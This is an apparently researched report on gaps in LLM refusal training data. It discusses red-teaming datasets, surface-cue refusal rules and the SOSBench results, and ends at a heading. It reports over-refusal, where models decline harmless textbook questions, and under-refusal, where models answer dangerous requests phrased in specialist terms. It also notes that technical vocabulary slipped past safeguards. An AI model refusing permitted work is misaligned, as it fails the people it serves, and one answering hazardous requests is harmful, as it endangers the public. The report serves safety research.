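# Thin coverage of expert biology, chemistry and cyber security requests in refusal training data

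## How models learn to refuse, and which requests are missing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, some of which covers weapons, poisons and ways to break into computers. Developers do not want the models to share all of this information, so they train them further, mostly by example, to decline certain requests. They collect requests that people might make, pair them with preferred responses or labels, and adjust the model until its replies follow the same pattern. These examples are the model's refusal training data.

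Red-teamers often write the requests used in refusal training. They try to make a model behave harmfully so that developers can measure the failure or train it away, and they often have no specialist training in the field a request concerns. This hardly matters for insults or petty fraud, but it might matter a great deal in biology, chemistry and cyber security, where the most dangerous requests may be ones that only someone with professional or doctoral-level knowledge would think of making. Users of some models report that the models refuse questions from school textbooks in these fields but answer dangerous questions phrased the way a specialist would. Thin coverage of specialists' requests in the training data could account for both failures.

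### From example requests to a refusal

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the process at the AI company Anthropic. A red-teamer talks with an AI assistant and tries to make it misbehave. After each turn, the red-teamer sees two possible replies and picks the more harmful one. Anthropic used these pairs to train a preference model, a second model that gives lower scores to more harmful replies.

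The score then shaped the assistant in one of two ways. In rejection sampling, the assistant drafts sixteen replies and the system keeps the two that score best. In reinforcement learning, training shifts the assistant towards replies that the preference model scores highly. Refusals tend to win comparisons about harm, so the assistant can learn to refuse without anyone writing a rule about when to do so. Ganguli and colleagues found the rejection-sampling assistants the hardest to provoke into harmful replies, but noted that they tended to be harmless by being evasive. They also trained the preference model on comparisons of helpfulness, because a model can always avoid harm by never helping.

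Everything in this chain depends on the red-teamer's choice between two replies. Anthropic let the red-teamers, who were crowdworkers of unknown expertise, decide what "harmful" meant. If one reply about a laboratory method is vague and the other contains a working detail, a generalist may not know which is more harmful.

Other pipelines use labelled requests more directly. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a harmful request together with a refusal, or a harmless request together with a helpful answer, and adjust the model to make that response more likely. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

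$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(\text{request}, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(\text{request}, \text{answer})$$

where $\ell$ measures how unlikely the model currently finds the desired response, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refused examples count against the answered ones. At $\alpha = 1$ only the refusals count. The formula has no term for requests that are in neither set, so how the model treats those is a matter of generalisation.

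Users meet both trained refusals, which the model itself produces as a result of this training, and filter refusals, which a separate classifier imposes after screening the request or the answer. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on biological research tasks and found filters at all four companies. Most of the refusals they recorded came from these filters, before the model could reason about the task. The difference matters when looking for the cause of a refusal, because retraining the model has no effect on a filter that blocks the request first.

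Both kinds of refusal depend on examples, though. A filter is usually a model too, and it learns from requests and responses labeled, for example, "harmful" or "harmless". It can learn the same sort of shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audited one filter training set and found that it lacked a combination of features, and the filters tested made the corresponding mistake.

### Two ways to get it wrong

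Over-refusal means declining a request the model should answer, and under-refusal means answering one it should decline. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates over-refusal with a mild example, a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and a harder one, a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for.

In the sciences it helps to separate how alarming a question sounds from how much knowledge it takes to ask. Consider two harmless questions:

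- *Textbook-level:* "How does botulinum toxin stop a muscle from contracting?" The question names one of the most poisonous substances known. The answer is standard teaching material.
- *Expert-level:* "My enzyme comes off the nickel column in two peaks. Is that more likely to be aggregation or a truncated product?" Nothing in it sounds alarming. To write it, someone has to have purified a protein, and to judge whether the answer is any good takes much the same background.

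The second question is innocent, but a dangerous expert-level request can look similar, with plenty of routine technical vocabulary and few words that would frighten a layperson. A generalist trying to provoke a model with questions about biology is more likely to name a famous disease than to ask about the step where a practitioner gets stuck.

Generalists may also misjudge requests that other people write. Cui and colleagues asked three hired workers and one of the paper's authors, who served as the expert, whether each of 100 prompts was safe. The workers were right on 71 to 78 per cent and the expert on 94 per cent. For instance, the workers mistook a question about controversial ways to get rich quickly for one about illegal ways. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because the correct label was decided by a majority vote that included the expert and a panel of language models. But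 these prompts covered everyday topics, and generalists are unlikely to do better on virology.

### An invented example

The following illustration is made up, and much simpler than any real model. Suppose every request has two yes/no features:

- **A**: it contains an alarming word.
- **D**: it asks for dangerous operational detail, the kind of detail someone could act on.

Only D makes a request harmful. A is a surface cue, a word or phrase that correlates with harmful requests in the training data.

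Of the 10,000 requests in the training data, 100 have both features and are paired with refusals. The other 9,900 have neither feature and are paired with answers. A dataset might look roughly like this if the dangerous requests came from generalists, who write ones that sound dangerous, and the rest were ordinary requests about recipes and spreadsheets.

Four rules get all 10,000 requests right: "refuse if A", "refuse if D", "refuse if A and D" and "refuse if A or D". The training objective therefore does not distinguish between them. The rules give different answers only on requests with exactly one of the two features, and the data contain none of those, so ten times as much data of the same kind would not help.

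| Rule the model might learn | Textbook question (A only) | Expert request (D only) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if A | refuses, wrongly | answers, wrongly |
| Refuse if D | answers | refuses |
| Refuse if A and D | answers | answers, wrongly |
| Refuse if A or D | refuses, wrongly | refuses |

A model that has learned to refuse any request containing an alarming word fits its training data perfectly, but it shows both of the failures that users complain about. It refuses harmless requests that contain such words and answers dangerous requests that don't. Models may be more likely to learn this rule than to learn to refuse requests for dangerous detail, because spotting a word is easy and recognising dangerous detail takes knowledge of the field.

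Suppose the developer notices the over-refusal and adds textbook questions with proper answers to the training data. These examples rule out "refuse if A" and "refuse if A or D", but not "refuse if A and D". A model that follows this last rule answers textbook questions, which fixes the over-refusal, but it still has the less visible problem of answering the dangerous expert request.

If the developer instead hires specialists to write dangerous expert requests and adds them with refusals, the data rule out "refuse if A" and "refuse if A and D". But "refuse if A or D" still fits the data, so the model still refuses the textbook question. "Refuse if D" is the only one of these rules that fits only when the data contain both refused expert requests and answered textbook questions.

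Mislabeled expert requests are a worse problem than missing ones. If a few dangerous expert requests do reach the data, a generalist may see nothing alarming in them and label them as fine to answer. Those examples then contradict "refuse if D", the one correct rule. Specialists are therefore needed to label the requests as well as to write them.

### How far real models behave like this

A single word can change whether a model refuses, independently of what the request asks for. For each of eight open models, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that the model refused and replaced one ordinary word with a synonym that had no harmful association. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas replacing a word that their method had marked as irrelevant changed the rate by at most 2 points. In one of the models,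 they also added single words, mostly sexual or violent terms, to harmless prompts that it almost never refused, and refusals rose by 37 points more than with neutral words. These are small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and the experiments do not show that refusal training created the sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues say they rely on earlier literature for that link.

Xue and colleagues tested the link with training data. They reasoned that training ties every part of a refused request to refusal, including the harmless parts. In a request for help with a deceptive advertisement, for example, these include a polite opening and the making of a video. They had a language model remove the harmful part from each refused training example. A version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 4 per cent of the resulting requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused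 all of them. Mixing in general harmless examples, at $\alpha = 0.2$, lowered this to 71 per cent.

Harmless examples seem to prevent unnecessary refusals best when they resemble the harmful ones. With about 22,000 general harmless examples, the same model refused 96 per cent of a set of primary-school arithmetic problems. With 248 harmless examples derived from the cleaned-up requests, it refused 1 per cent. Refusals of difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench fell from nearly 100 to 59 per cent, which is still high. The model also became somewhat worse at refusing harmful requests, and on one test set the share that got through rose from 1.4 to 8 per cent. In the invented example, the added textbook questions did not weaken refusal of requests with both features, so the real model has evidently not learned a clean rule.

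López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found a similar pattern on political persuasion. They wanted a model that declines to write manipulative propaganda but still answers factual questions about an election. Training on refusal examples alone raised refusals of the target requests from 9 to 85 per cent, but it also raised refusals on XSTest, a standard set of 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, from 2 to 74 per cent. They then added pairs of prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. On pairs held back for testing, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 33 to 4 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 92 to 88 per cent. The training sets they compared did not match perfectly, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

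The same experiments found another gap in the data, caused by how the refusals were generated rather than by who wrote the requests. The developers had the model generate its own refusals, but the first attempt produced no usable refusal for 8,009 harmful prompts, a fifth of the total. The standard procedure drops such prompts, though they may be the hardest cases. Repeated attempts reduced the number without a usable refusal to 79.

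Both training experiments mainly supply the A-only half of the missing data, and neither covers requests that take specialist knowledge to write. They are therefore good evidence about over-refusal, but provide little evidence about whether a model would answer a dangerous expert request.

Refusal also involves more than a single rule. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, and that the two do not always match. A model might thus represent an expert's request as harmful and answer anyway. In that case it lacks the link between recognizing harm and refusing, which training examples could perhaps still teach.

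### Three explanations to test

The missing-examples explanation is that a model refuses based on surface cues because its refusal training data never separated those cues from danger. If so, the same model should refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous and answer dangerous requests that sound harmless. Its refusals should follow vocabulary more closely than hazard. Adding training examples of both kinds of request should fix both errors, while adding only one kind should fix only one.

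A developer may knowingly refuse harmless biology questions to prevent a rare catastrophe. Wintermute and colleagues treat strictness as a threshold that each developer may set differently, and hold that no single refusal rate is correct. If so, over-refusal and under-refusal should trade off, and Cui and colleagues found this pattern across 32 models. The models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

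That correlation is weaker evidence for deliberate choice than it seems. A language model was told to write toxic prompts that other models would reject, so most of them presumably sound toxic. Models that differ in how strongly they react to alarming words would show the same correlation. Cui and colleagues suspect that the training data label strong words as toxic, though they had no access to those data. Strictness alone also doesn't easily explain why a model would refuse a textbook question and answer a dangerous one. If the model applied a threshold to a good measure of danger, it would answer the textbook question whenever it answered the dangerous one.

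In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training is brittle because it teaches the model to either comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent, rather than to judge the answer it would give. They show two prompts that ask for the same technical information in different words. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, answered one in full and flatly refused the other.

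Sorting requests into "comply" and "refuse" works especially badly for dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For the same request, a general explanation may be fine where a complete protocol would not be. Yuan and colleagues write that under a comply-or-refuse policy, the people who set the rules must either be overly conservative or risk releasing dangerous information. In the invented example, D would then be a feature of the reply more than of the request, and no label on the request could be right. If this is the main problem, collecting more requests should help less than scoring the answers, which OpenAI has since started doing.

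The explanations can be true at the same time, and one can cause another. A developer that knows it has few specialist examples, and cannot tell which expert requests its model would wrongly answer, has good reason to filter the whole field strictly. Outsiders would correctly see the filter as a deliberate choice, but the missing examples would be the reason for it.

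## Anthropic's 2022 red-team data: who wrote the requests and what they asked

The missing-examples explanation holds only if the people who write refusal training data seldom write expert-level requests. Outsiders usually cannot check this because developers keep the data private. Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset is the best-documented early exception. In August 2022 the company released 38,961 attacks, its term for the red-teamers' conversations with its assistants. The accompanying paper describes the pay, the procedure and the researchers' doubts. The assistants are long out of date, and the dataset is not evidence of what current models learn from. It is useful as history because it records in unusual detail how a careful collection effort can miss the requests that only a specialist would write.

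### How Anthropic collected the attacks

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Anthropic instructed them to "make the AI behave badly" in an open-ended conversation and gave four example topics. Workers could ask about the assistant's opinions of other cultures, steer an ordinary chat towards inappropriate remarks, ask for help with a crime such as robbing a bank, or get the assistant to make offensive statements without requesting them outright. Anthropic also encouraged workers to invent their own topics.

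Each worker wrote a short plan and then talked with the assistant for about four turns, picking the more harmful of two replies each time. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each task of five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. After interviewing people who look after content moderators, Anthropic tried to spare its workers distress by urging them to stay within their own tolerance for unpleasant subjects and making no topic compulsory.

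Anthropic used fewer than half of the attacks as training data. It trained the preference model, which scores replies for harm, on the 17,739 attacks against one assistant. That assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model whose only safeguard was a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic collected the other attacks mainly to compare models of different sizes and with different safeguards.

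Anthropic had little information about the expertise of its 324 workers. Of these, 115 answered a demographic survey, and 74 of those had a college degree or more, including 12 with a graduate or professional degree. The survey recorded their level of education but not their field of study. Because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not link them to the attacks.

### What the workers asked for

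Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag each attack in a random sample of 1,000 with up to two of 20 topics. The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. Writing a request on any of these five topics takes no professional training. Terrorism and organised crime was among the rarer tags. The sample covers only about 3 per cent of the data, though, so it could have missed a small group of technical requests.

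*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper about a more structured way of red-teaming, later used more of the data to compare conversations from several sources. One sample came from Anthropic's attacks, another from the team's own exercise, and a third from real conversations that users had flagged because a company's AI system had behaved badly. An algorithm sorted the conversations by meaning into twenty clusters, which reviewers then named.

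| Cluster (selected) | Anthropic attacks (3,767) | Flagged real conversations (3,165) | STAR exercise (3,976) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help requests for malicious acts | 797 | 13 | 39 |
| Creative writing, sexually explicit | 613 | 152 | 65 |
| Crime, malicious use | 564 | 54 | 126 |
| Drugs and explosives | 348 | 49 | 126 |
| Gender and race bias, women | 140 | 65 | 1,013 |
| Medical, wellness | 139 | 124 | 564 |
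| Account passwords and security, stories | 9 | 83 | 10 |
| Image analysis, software | 1 | 426 | 0 |

Dangerous chemistry does appear in Anthropic's data. About 9 per cent of the sampled attacks fell into the cluster on drugs and explosives, and Ganguli and colleagues mention workers who asked how to make a bomb or an illegal drug. These hazards are well known, and the requests name them. The requests combine an alarming word with a demand for operational detail, in the terms of the invented example, so a model cannot learn from them to tell the two apart.

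The data contain almost no cyber security requests. Anthropic had trained its models partly on Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that tried to exploit the models' ability to write programs. In the comparison, the software cluster contains one attack and 426 flagged conversations. Users may have flagged many of those conversations because the code was wrong, so the 426 figure doesn't measure misuse. It does show that people were using such systems for software, a subject Anthropic's red-teamers hardly touched.

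Biology has no cluster of its own, and the closest is medicine and wellness. Neither the tags nor the clusters identify requests that took specialist knowledge to write, so the number of such requests is unknown. The argument that they are scarce is based on which topics were common.

The dataset is also narrower than its 38,961 attacks suggest. About 15 per cent of the workers, some 50 people, produced about 80 per cent of the attacks, so the data mostly lacks whatever those 50 did not think of. To save effort, some workers sent the same request for an insulting term repeatedly, with a different group of people or a different first letter each time. These attacks add to the count but give a model little more to learn from.

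### How far raters agreed on success

Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether people agree that an attack has worked. Three reviewers read each of the 1,000 sampled conversations and gave their own rating from 0 to 4, which made four ratings with that of the worker who had written the attack. The researchers summarised the agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by luck:

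$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same rating, averaged over all conversations, and $P_e$ is the share expected to match if the raters had assigned the same mix of ratings at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The four raters reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32. Part of the disagreement comes from the five-point scale, because kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as just as serious a disagreement as a 0 against a 4. When the researchers reduced the scale to two values, with 3 and 4 counting as success, kappa rose to 0.49. If half of all ratings were "successful", chance alone would make 50 pairs of ratings in 100 agree, and a kappa of 0.49 would correspond to about 75 in 100. Leaving out the workers who wrote the attacks raised kappa further, to 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues describe the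 overall agreement as poor to fair.

Missing expertise does not fully explain the low agreement between raters, since most of the sampled attacks were about insults, prejudice and violence, where people disagree for other reasons. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals and fact-checkers rate the relevant topics, and people from the targeted groups rate hate speech and stereotypes. Their raters still reached only 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa on which 0 and 1 mean the same things. The kappa shows that Anthropic's labels were noisy even on subjects that any adult can judge. When a reply is technical, the rater may also not know whether it is correct.

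### Why generalists rarely write expert-level requests

A generalist can name a notorious poison or disease, but someone who has never tried a laboratory procedure does not know which step practitioners get stuck on, and so cannot ask about it. Anthropic's instructions asked for creativity, but that does not replace this knowledge.

For the Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* (2024), 40 postgraduates in health and climate science spent two hours in October 2023 trying to make Meta's Llama 2 produce false scientific claims. The model's safeguards generally held on well-known themes such as covid-19 and climate denial, but less well on specific scientific topics. Participants reported that technical vocabulary from their fields often got past the safeguards, and the society concluded that their specialisms had exposed weaknesses.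 The exercise had no comparison group of generalists, concerned disinformation rather than weapons, and relied partly on what participants said afterwards. Still, the results are what one would expect if the model's refusals depended on familiar words.

Background does not always help an attacker. In the STAR exercise, red-teamers who belonged to a stereotyped group were no better than others at getting the model to produce stereotypes about that group. However, common stereotypes are more widely known than laboratory practice.

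Lack of knowledge also can't explain everything that is missing, such as requests for malicious code. Most of the 324 workers were probably college-educated, so it is unlikely that none of them could program, and asking an assistant for a malicious program takes very little skill anyway.

A generalist can tell at once whether a model has produced an insult, but not whether a convincing chemical procedure would work. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the requests for bombs and drugs. They write that judging the replies took training in the field, and say of the workers, "we were not sure whether or not they had the required domain expertise".

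The researchers also tried asking workers how actionable the assistant's replies were, which is the most important question for dangerous knowledge, but they dropped the ratings because no clear signal emerged. When they checked some of the personal information that workers had drawn out of the assistant, they found that it had made up addresses. They had trouble verifying other items, such as identity numbers. The assistant could also make up a step in a chemical reaction, and a worker would probably rate that reply a success.

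The difficulty of judging also affects which requests people write. A worker who cannot tell whether a technical attack is making progress has good reason to drop it and return to subjects where the result is clear. Weidinger and colleagues argue that open-ended red-teaming drifts towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses in this way, and that rewarding easily identified harms strengthens the drift, but they did not measure either effect.

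The pay rewarded speed, since workers who completed more tasks per hour earned more. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could complete at least two tasks an hour, which at five conversations a task leaves about six minutes for each. A conversation earned the worker between 1.50 and 1.90 dollars. A worker who spent half an hour reading about a technique to ask a better question would have earned the same for it as for a templated insult. Ganguli and colleagues note that this gave workers on Mechanical Turk an incentive to develop templates.

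Anthropic's advisers had recommended paying for time instead of quotas, out of concern for workers' stress. The company did so for the reviewers, all of whom came from Upwork, but not for the Mechanical Turk workers, who made up most of the red team. The released data identify which attacks came from Upwork, so researchers could check whether hourly pay was associated with more technical requests, although 17 people are too few to settle the question. Hourly pay would not be enough by itself. Weidinger and colleagues paid their 225 red-teamers by the hour to remove any incentive to rush, and none of their sampled conversations fell into the software cluster.

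The instructions name no specialist field and don't encourage workers to choose one. None of the four example topics concerns biology, chemistry or computing. The advice to stay within their own risk tolerance was humane, but it also let workers avoid subjects that felt dangerous or difficult. Ganguli and colleagues write that they could have told workers that attacks involving code were possible, but chose not to, to avoid limiting creativity. They add that they do not know what the right balance is.

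The most important reason for the thin coverage of cyber security is probably that it didn't occur to people that the assistant could program, since many of them could have written such requests. Lack of knowledge is the bigger limit in biology, because a worker told to "ask about virology" still has to know what to ask.

Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in outside organisations that specialise in particular fields, which would supply people who can both write expert-level requests and judge the replies. They also suggested letting crowdworkers mark attacks that need domain expertise to evaluate. This would help with a request for bomb-making instructions, where the need for expertise is obvious, but much less with a request that looks routine and whose danger only an expert would recognise. Their other suggestion was to combine open exploration with a list of possible harms drawn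 up in advance.

### What different instructions would change

Instructions are the easiest of these things to change, and the STAR exercise shows how strongly they can steer topics. Each red-teamer received automatically assembled instructions that specified a rule for the model to break, how aggressive to be, a type of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. The resulting 8,360 conversations followed the instructions. In the sample, 1,013 of STAR's conversations concerned gender and race bias, chiefly about women, compared with 140 of Anthropic's. The two projects also differed in other ways, including the assistant, the year and the pay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of instructions.

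Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording in red-teaming instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The title refers to the psychological finding that people decide differently when the same problem is worded differently. The researchers took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's from 2022, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to mental health) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. Another copy of the model then acted as the red-teamer, writing 100 attacks per version and refining them automatically. The researchers sent the attacks to five openly available models, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts were usable. A further model judged whether each attempt had drawn out a harmful answer.

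No people took part in the study, so it is only indirect evidence of what crowdworkers would write. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with people. The study measured how often attacks succeeded, but not how varied or technical they were.

Instructions with examples succeeded in 21.7 per cent of attempts, against 14.4 per cent for those without. However, only two of the five original templates contained examples, and those two differed from the rest in many other ways that could account for part of this gap. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that left it undefined, at 15.1 against 18.7 per cent. Short and long instructions succeeded more often than those of middle length. The features of the instructions together explained about 6 per cent of the variation in success, or about 10 per cent when the statistical model also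 included the target model, the kind of harm and the original template. Feffer and colleagues stress that the kind of harm an instruction names shifted the odds of success almost as much as the choice of target model, by a factor of about 1.24 against 1.31. That is fair, but the full statistical model left most of the variation unexplained.

The part of the experiment most relevant to specialist requests is how detailed the instructions were. For bodily harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific, falling from 14.6 per cent when they named only the general kind of harm to 12.5 per cent when they named a particular poison. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded model, succeeded in 13.9 per cent of attempts under the general instruction and about 5 per cent under each of the two more specific ones. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that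 respond when an instruction leads the attacker towards a well-known danger.

If people behave similarly, a developer cannot close the gap just by telling generalists to ask about poisons. The generalists would send more requests that name the poison, which models already tend to refuse, because being told to ask about a field doesn't teach someone to write about it as a practitioner would.

### What changed after 2022

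Experts became more common in red-teaming, at least in published exercises. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, of which 38 relied on people. Among those whose participants they classify, nine used experts in the relevant field and two, including Anthropic's 2022 project, used crowdworkers. Ganguli and colleagues mention that OpenAI had already chosen domain experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2. In one recent exercise, cyber security professionals earned 2,000 dollars for ten hours' work, more than ten times the hourly rate on Mechanical Turk in 2022.

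Weidinger and colleagues warn that specialists may find it harder to use their knowledge in newer, more controlled formats with fixed instructions, and suggest giving them the instructions only as a starting point. The Royal Society dealt with this by having an advisory group of health and climate scientists help write the challenges, so that experts shaped the instructions as well as the attacks.

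The case studies in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) illustrate that a team's composition still shapes what an exercise finds. None of them fully reported its costs, so it is hard to say how much specialist coverage a given budget would buy. Many organisations still publish little or none of their red-team instructions, sometimes because the text could help an attacker, and specialists who write dangerous requests have even more reason to keep them secret. An outsider who reads that a model withstood red-teaming often cannot tell whether anyone asked it an expert-level question.

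Much of the red-teaming has also moved from people to models, and 190 of the 228 works describe automated methods. These methods often instruct the attacking model to act as an expert but seldom specify what kind, and they tend to request harm in general more than harm in a particular field. Automation removes the problem of pay but leaves open who checks that the requests are realistic and the answers dangerous. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026), a workshop outline for researchers and practitioners, still lists ways of calibrating automated red-teaming against human expertise among the things to be built.

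More expert red-teaming does not necessarily improve refusal training data. The STAR and Royal Society exercises were tests, and neither report describes training a model on the requests. Anthropic did use its 2022 red-team attacks in training. The attacks remain public, and the company recommended them for building classifiers of harmful content but said it would not update them. A developer who uses them for this today gets many attacks involving insults and crimes, but very few about code.

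## SOSBench: harmful requests that take scientific knowledge to write

If refusal training data contain few requests in specialist language, a model will probably refuse a dangerous request less often when a technical term replaces the hazard's familiar name. General safety tests barely measure this. AdvBench (2023) and StrongReject (2024) consist mostly of requests that anyone could write, such as a plain demand for bomb-making instructions, and their few questions on biology or chemistry require only basic knowledge. *SOSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attempts to fill this gap with 3,000 harmful requests, 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology.

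### Building requests from regulations

Jiang and colleagues took their hazards from official documents rather than their own sense of what is alarming. Experts read regulations and standards from the World Health Organization, the United Nations, US government agencies and others, and listed the terms that these documents classify as hazardous. For chemistry, they used a fire-safety standard that rates substances for flammability and instability, and kept only those with the top rating on both.

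The public knows many of these names, so the team looked up alternatives in scientific databases. To take a harmless example, a chemist may also call aspirin acetylsalicylic acid or write it as C₉H₈O₄. The pool included both the familiar names and the alternatives.

The team then put the names into sentences, some adapted from AdvBench and others written from real incidents, with help from experts in the fields. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the results into more varied requests. Three small open models answered each request, a safety classifier marked the answers as harmful or not, and the team dropped requests that got no harmful answer. This filtering makes SOSBench harder than an unfiltered set would be.

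Most of the scientific knowledge in a SOSBench request is in a single term. A generalist with a chemical dictionary could write many of these requests, and few of them ask about the step where a practitioner gets stuck. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty. It rated 28 per cent of the requests as naming the hazard in plain language, 62 per cent as using domain terms or formulas, and only 10 per cent as taking professional knowledge to understand. But answering 57 per cent of them takes graduate-level expertise or a professional licence. So SOSBench mainly tests whether a model still refuses when the vocabulary changes. BioTIER, a biology-only test, comes closer to real expert-level requests because specialists wrote its 542 questions.

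The requests also vary in seriousness. GPT-4.1 classified 41 per cent of them under illegal acts, 26 per cent under unlicensed advice and high-risk decisions, 15 per cent under misinformation and 12 per cent under self-harm. Only 24 per cent are mainly requests for step-by-step instructions. The benchmark counts misleading health advice and instructions for making an explosive as the same kind of failure.

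### Results by field

Jiang and colleagues report the share of requests that each model answered in breach of a written policy, so a lower share is safer. GPT-5 graded the answers, and it agreed with the researchers on 85 per cent of a sample they had labelled by hand. When a company's model displayed its reasoning, GPT-5 graded that too, so a model could fail for what it wrote before declining.

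The results cover 26 entries. Three Claude models appear twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The table gives the percentage of policy-breaking answers, and its last row averages all 26 entries.

| Model | Chemistry | Biology | Medicine | Pharmacology | Physics | Psychology | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 16 | 6 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
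| GPT-5 | 12 | 11 | 33 | 42 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | 37 | 57 | 85 | 41 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama 405B | 47 | 59 | 69 | 76 | 44 | 57 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 86 | 87 | 92 | 72 | 82 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 81 | 81 | 96 | 87 | 81 | 85 |
| Average | 42 | 46 | 55 | 68 | 44 | 46 | 50 |

Jiang and colleagues summarise the rates as about 30 to 50 per cent, but individual models range from 11 to 88 per cent. This spread matters more than the average because all the models faced the same requests and some developers' models refused most of them. The newest models in the results date from August 2025, so the figures are not a guide to the models people use now.

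### Chemistry

Chemistry has the lowest average, which may be because the team selected substances that burn and explode without considering toxicity. Generalists do think to ask about explosives. Crowdworkers in 2022 asked how to make bombs, and AdvBench contains such requests too, so models have probably been trained to refuse many similar ones. A good result on SOSBench's chemistry part is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a request about a nerve agent.

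Pharmacology fits this account less well, because models did worst there even though its requests include making controlled drugs, a subject the crowdworkers also raised. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier safety tests covered the field less, and they recommend involving domain experts in safety training. Another possible reason is that the names of many controlled drugs also appear in ordinary medical questions, which models learn to answer.

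Lack of chemical knowledge does not explain why models comply with harmful chemistry requests. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk assessment of 18 models, includes 408 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of chemical weapons and explosives. Two human experts working without reference material scored 43 per cent, DeepSeek-V3 scored 77 per cent, and a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters scored 54 per cent. The same release of DeepSeek-V3 broke policy on 60 per cent of SOSBench's chemistry requests.

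Specialist training doesn't make a model safer either. ChemDFM, a model built for chemistry, gave policy-breaking answers to 45 per cent of the chemistry requests. Jiang and colleagues also tried a method meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. On the open model Mixtral, it cut the share of policy-breaking answers from 79 to 57 per cent in biology, but only from 67 to 66 per cent in chemistry.

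### The same models on plainer requests

To show a weakness specific to technical requests, a study has to compare a model's answers to technical and plain ones. In one such comparison, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave almost no harmful answers on AdvBench but gave policy-violating answers to half of SOSBench. The gap is large, but the two tests had different graders and cover different subjects, and only SOSBench was filtered to remove requests that no small model would answer.

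Shanghai AI Lab provides a better comparison in biology. Its researchers gave the models 297 explicitly harmful questions, such as how to make a named virus, and the 600 biology requests from what was apparently an earlier version of SOSBench. They report refusal rates, so higher numbers are safer here.

| Model | Explicit biology questions refused (%) | SOSBench biology refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
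| o4-mini | 100 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 90 | 96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 90 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 65 |
| Average of 21 entries | 73 | 45 |

The 21 entries again count some models both with and without reasoning. Of these, 19 refused SOSBench less often than the explicit questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning refused it more often. The figures agree fairly well with those of Jiang and colleagues. o4-mini refused 75 per cent of SOSBench requests here, and 26 per cent of its answers broke policy in Jiang's results, although GPT-4o looks about 13 points safer in Jiang's results than it does here.

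An average drop of 28 points is substantial, and it is the best measure in either study of weak resistance to technical requests, but it is a rough one. The explicit questions name the hazard and ask how to make it, whereas many SOSBench requests probably ask for bad advice or misleading text about a disease, which a model might provide even if asked in plain language. A cleaner test would give a model the same request twice, once with the familiar name and once with the technical one.

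### FORTRESS: harmful requests with harmless counterparts

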